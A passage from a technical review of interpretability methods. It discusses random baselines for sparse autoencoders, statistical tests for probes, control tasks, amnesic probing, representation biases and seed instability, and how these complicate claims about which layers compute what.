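| | Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| | Editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 of 26 | Explained variance | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| | Probing | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
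| | Editing | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 of 32 | Explained variance | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| | Probing | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| | Editing | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Automatic descriptions of features were also almost as accurate for the soft-frozen SAE (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, so good scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

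"Match" is too strong, because the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, with only three runs per setting. The soft-frozen SAE came closest, but it is far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along something it has learned, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Still, even random directions give a probing accuracy of about 0.7, so a similar score for a trained SAE is, by itself, little evidence that training helped. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

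### Dead salmon and statistical tests

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and proposes treating an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate and testing it against alternatives.

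The simplest alternative is that a network with random weights would give the same result. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to B random copies of it, and then calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 4 of 100 random copies do at least as well as the trained network, p is 5/101, or just under the conventional limit of 0.05. Twenty copies are enough to get p below that limit if none of them does as well as the trained network.

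The paper applies this test to linear probes at every layer, with 100 random copies for each of three tasks:

| Task and model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Every layer is better | No layer is significantly better, though the gap grows in later layers |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
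| Location of places, Pythia-160M | Even the embeddings do far better | The final layers are clearly better |

The embeddings of place names account for about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. With random layers, this falls to about 38 per cent by the end of the network, while the trained layers do somewhat better. The meaning of a flat curve therefore depends on the baseline. If the figure stayed at 45 per cent throughout a trained network, its layers would seem useless compared with the embeddings but useful compared with random layers. The paper also warns that the result for parts of speech doesn't mean the other layers lack this information, since much of it is available from the words themselves.

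Comparison with random copies is a weak test, because several incompatible explanations may pass it. In the paper's example, A and B both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Removing either one has no effect because the other remains. If A and B were in different layers, removing one layer at a time would make both look unnecessary. However, setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output, which shows that A matters. The paper therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence, along with the uncertainty, and asking which further interventions could distinguish them.

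Some researchers expect better methods to solve these problems without a general statistical framework. According to the paper, many of the improvements so far, such as limiting the capacity of probes or adding random baselines, are statistical remedies introduced one at a time. The paper also acknowledges that formal tests don't suit exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses.

### Labels without meaning

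A probe has weights of its own, so it can succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by training the same kind of probe on a task whose labels mean nothing. For parts of speech, they give every distinct word a random tag and keep it the same wherever the word appears. "Cat" might always be a verb, for example. Nothing about language predicts these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They define

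selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that reads parts of speech from a language model with a prompt instead of a separate classifier. Accuracy was 94.28 per cent on the real tags and 74.48 per cent on the random ones, and the difference between the two is a selectivity of 19.80. A probe with the same accuracy on the real tags but only 50 per cent on the random ones would have a selectivity of 44.28, which would be better evidence that it found grammar in the representation. If selectivity is low, the grammar may still be there, but the probe's success can't show whether it is. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on parts of speech.

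The control task has critics. In *Probing via Prompting*, the proposed method scored worst on selectivity, despite other evidence that it was the least prone to learning the task by itself. The control relies on representations containing nothing that helps with the random tags, but a representation that identifies the word does help, because each word has only one tag. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control it always has the same tag, so memorisation is the best strategy. They agree that probes need a baseline, but they reject this one.

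Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the representations. A probe that has to memorise the labels needs a longer code than one that doesn't, even if both end up equally accurate. They report that this measure works without the tuning that ordinary probes need to become selective.

Control labels can also remove a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. To prevent this, the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the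 real labels, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Similarly, shuffling labels only among equally common words could help with determiners, which a lens reads early partly because they are common.

### Erasing what a probe can read

Even a highly selective probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Suppose a network learns to recognise digits in coloured images. Colour may pass through its layers because nothing removes it, and a probe could then read the colour perfectly even if colour never affects the network's answer.

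*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removes a property from a model's representation and measures how the model's behaviour changes. It tests, for example, whether BERT needs part-of-speech information to predict words. How well a probe could extract a property from the representation did not correlate with how important that property was for the task.

The simplest way to remove a property is to erase the direction that a linear probe uses. If w is that direction, with length 1, then

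h′ = h − (w·h)w

For h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), erasing w from h gives (0, 4), so a probe can no longer detect the property from the first number alone. A new probe may detect it along another direction, so the procedure has to continue until no linear probe succeeds. Even then, h may still encode the property non-linearly. Erasing a direction also removes everything else that varies along it, so a fair test compares the resulting damage with the damage from erasing the same number of random directions.

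Despite these limits, probes are still useful for measuring what information is available at a layer. Alain and Bengio's comparison of probes with thermometers implies no more than that.

### An easy and a hard feature in the same layer

Comparing easy and hard tasks raises a different problem, which appears when researchers know exactly what a network computes. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer MLP on lists of 32 zeros and ones. It had to report two unrelated features at once:

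easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The easy feature is just one of the inputs, while the hard one is a parity problem with four others. The network learned both perfectly, and both answers come from the last hidden layer through the same kind of linear step. To measure how strongly this layer represents each feature, they predicted its activations from the feature's value and calculated

share of variance explained = 1 − (variance left over) / (total variance)

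*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned both an easy feature and a hard one. The easy feature explains over 50 per cent of the variance in the network's representations, and the hard one only about 5 per cent. In a plot of the two strongest principal components, the inputs form two clusters that depend entirely on the easy feature. Anyone who looked only at this plot would think the network had learned nothing else.

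The order of learning accounts for part of the gap. When the network learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more of the variance. The gap also arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which produce different hidden activations. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the reverse". Lampinen and colleagues therefore also counted the variance explained by all 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs, which covers whichever method the network used. This change alone left a large gap, but the gap disappeared when the network had also learned the hard feature first.

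A feature's share of a layer's variance is a poor measure of how well the network can use that feature. Suppose a layer has two independent units. One is +3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and the other is +1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The easy feature then accounts for 90 per cent of the variance, but a linear output can recover both features without error.

Several methods used to compare easy and hard tasks give more weight to large differences in activation. Principal component analysis and CKA do this directly, and nearest-neighbour probes do it because they rely on distances. With a nearest-neighbour probe, variation from easier features can therefore hide a hard feature that a linear probe would find. This could make the answers to hard problems appear to settle in later layers than they do.

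The same bias could make late layers look less important for hard problems. If the intermediate results for a hard problem make up only a small part of what later layers add to the residual stream, losing them would hardly affect Csordás and colleagues' depth score. This might contribute to the flat scores on maths problems, though nobody appears to have tested it there.

The bias also affects comparisons between networks. A network trained on both features looks very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone and very different from one trained on the hard feature alone. Networks trained only on hard features can resemble each other less than they resemble networks trained on easy ones. Low similarity between two networks that learned a hard task therefore doesn't show that either failed or that they used different numbers of layers.

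Lampinen and colleagues discuss whether "bias" is the right word, given that the activations differ because the computations differ. They argue that the researcher's conclusions are biased either way. The pattern also appears in transformers and convolutional networks, though some combinations of task, architecture and training method can reverse it. A feature's frequency in the data or its place in the output sequence can produce a similar bias.

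SAEs have a related weakness: they can explain much of the variance in activations while missing most of the underlying features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial activations built from 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE, with dictionary sizes that matched the number of features. When every feature was equally common, the TopK type recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while the other three recovered almost none despite explaining about 67 per cent of the variance. In a more realistic version, the frequency of features ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000. All four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

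An SAE could thus make a layer with many rare features look simpler than it is. However, the artificial features occurred independently, unlike real ones. TopK's advantage also did not carry over to real language models.

### Another seed, another layer

The random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights also affects which features it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize their average similarity, once by comparing encoders and once by comparing decoders. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each comparison.

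In Pythia-160M, two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 33,000 features each shared 42 per cent of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the overlap was 30 per cent. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Shared features tended to have more accurate descriptions, but some unshared features were also easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

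If 70 per cent of features differ between two SAEs trained on the same layer, finding different features in layers 10 and 20 isn't evidence that the network has created new ones. Before claiming that a feature first appears in a certain layer, researchers would have to compare two SAEs from the same layer. They could also make the reverse error and overestimate how similar two layers are. Other researchers matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using a public collection of SAEs that all started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose think the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

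The instability varies between SAEs. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Standard ReLU SAEs shared more features than the newer TopK type, and earlier studies with smaller ReLU SAEs found that over 90 per cent of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose still consider SAEs useful as one practical way to divide up a layer's activations, but not as a complete list of what the model uses. Other measurements, such as prediction depth, are more repeatable.

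Results can also depend on which layer researchers pick. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a fully trained SAE scores well above one with random directions on the editing test (0.72 against 0.55), but at layer 19 their scores are close (0.51 and 0.49). The probing test shows the opposite pattern for JumpReLU, another type of SAE, with the fully trained version and the best version with random parts almost equal at layer 12 (0.704 and 0.702) but further apart at layer 19 (0.813 and 0.736). Researchers who tested only one of these layers would reach a different conclusion about which test is informative than those who tested only the other.

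Korznikov and colleagues saw something similar when they inspected SAE features in CLIP by eye. Some features in layers 3 and 9 were clearer than those of a random SAE, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds was nearly constant across the middle layers but lower in the earliest layers and the last layer. An apparent difference between early and middle layers could therefore partly reflect how reliably an SAE works at each depth.

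### What else changes with depth and difficulty

Even a reliable method can't show that difficulty causes a difference between layers if something else changes along with it. The number of classes and the final accuracy both affect how demanding a threshold is. The table shows how much of the improvement over guessing a probe must achieve to reach Masarczyk and colleagues' threshold of 95 per cent of the final accuracy:

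| Number of classes | Final accuracy 60% | Final accuracy 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 89% |
| 10 | 94% | 94% |
| 100 | 95% | 95% |

With ten or more classes, the threshold is almost equally hard to reach at any accuracy, so it can't explain why ResNet-34 needs more layers for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. With two classes, the threshold is easier to reach on tasks where accuracy is low. Probes on Gemma-7B had to achieve only 84 per cent of their improvement on StrategyQA, compared with 90 per cent on the easier Cities dataset. They still reached the threshold later on StrategyQA, so it doesn't explain the delay.

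Width affects probes because a linear classifier can fit any labels if it has enough input features. In a space with d dimensions, it can separate any two-way labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position. The first convolution of a standard VGG-16 produces 65,536 activations for a CIFAR-10 image, more than the 50,000 images in the training set. This probably explains why Baldock and colleagues could separate the whole training set after that layer. Testing the probe on new images reduces the problem, and comparing it with a probe on a random network of the same shape shows how much of the accuracy comes from width alone.

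Training length is harder to equalise. If two networks train for the same number of steps, the one with the harder task may be at an earlier stage of learning. But if they train to the same accuracy, one has had more time to change its layers. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, the easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had learned that feature. Masarczyk and colleagues kept the number of steps the same when they trained on 30 per cent of the classes, so each image appeared more than three times as often as in training on the full dataset. This repetition could partly explain differences in the length of the extractor.

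Residual connections affect both read-outs and interventions. They carry early information forward, so a probe on a late layer may detect information that came from an early layer or even the input. In the test with place names, much of the geographical information survived a pass through randomised transformer layers, which also have residual connections. These connections also allow researchers to skip a layer in a ResNet, whereas skipping one in a VGG network would cut off the layers after it. The two networks therefore differ in more than their number of layers, which complicates comparisons between them.

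Comparing inputs within one network avoids many of these problems. Gong and colleagues, for example, compared datasets this way, so width, training length and connections were the same for each. But the datasets differed in other ways, and low accuracy can come from noisy labels as well as from a problem that takes many steps. Jin and colleagues kept more constant when they added a meaningless string to the start of each text, but the string made the texts longer as well as harder to classify.
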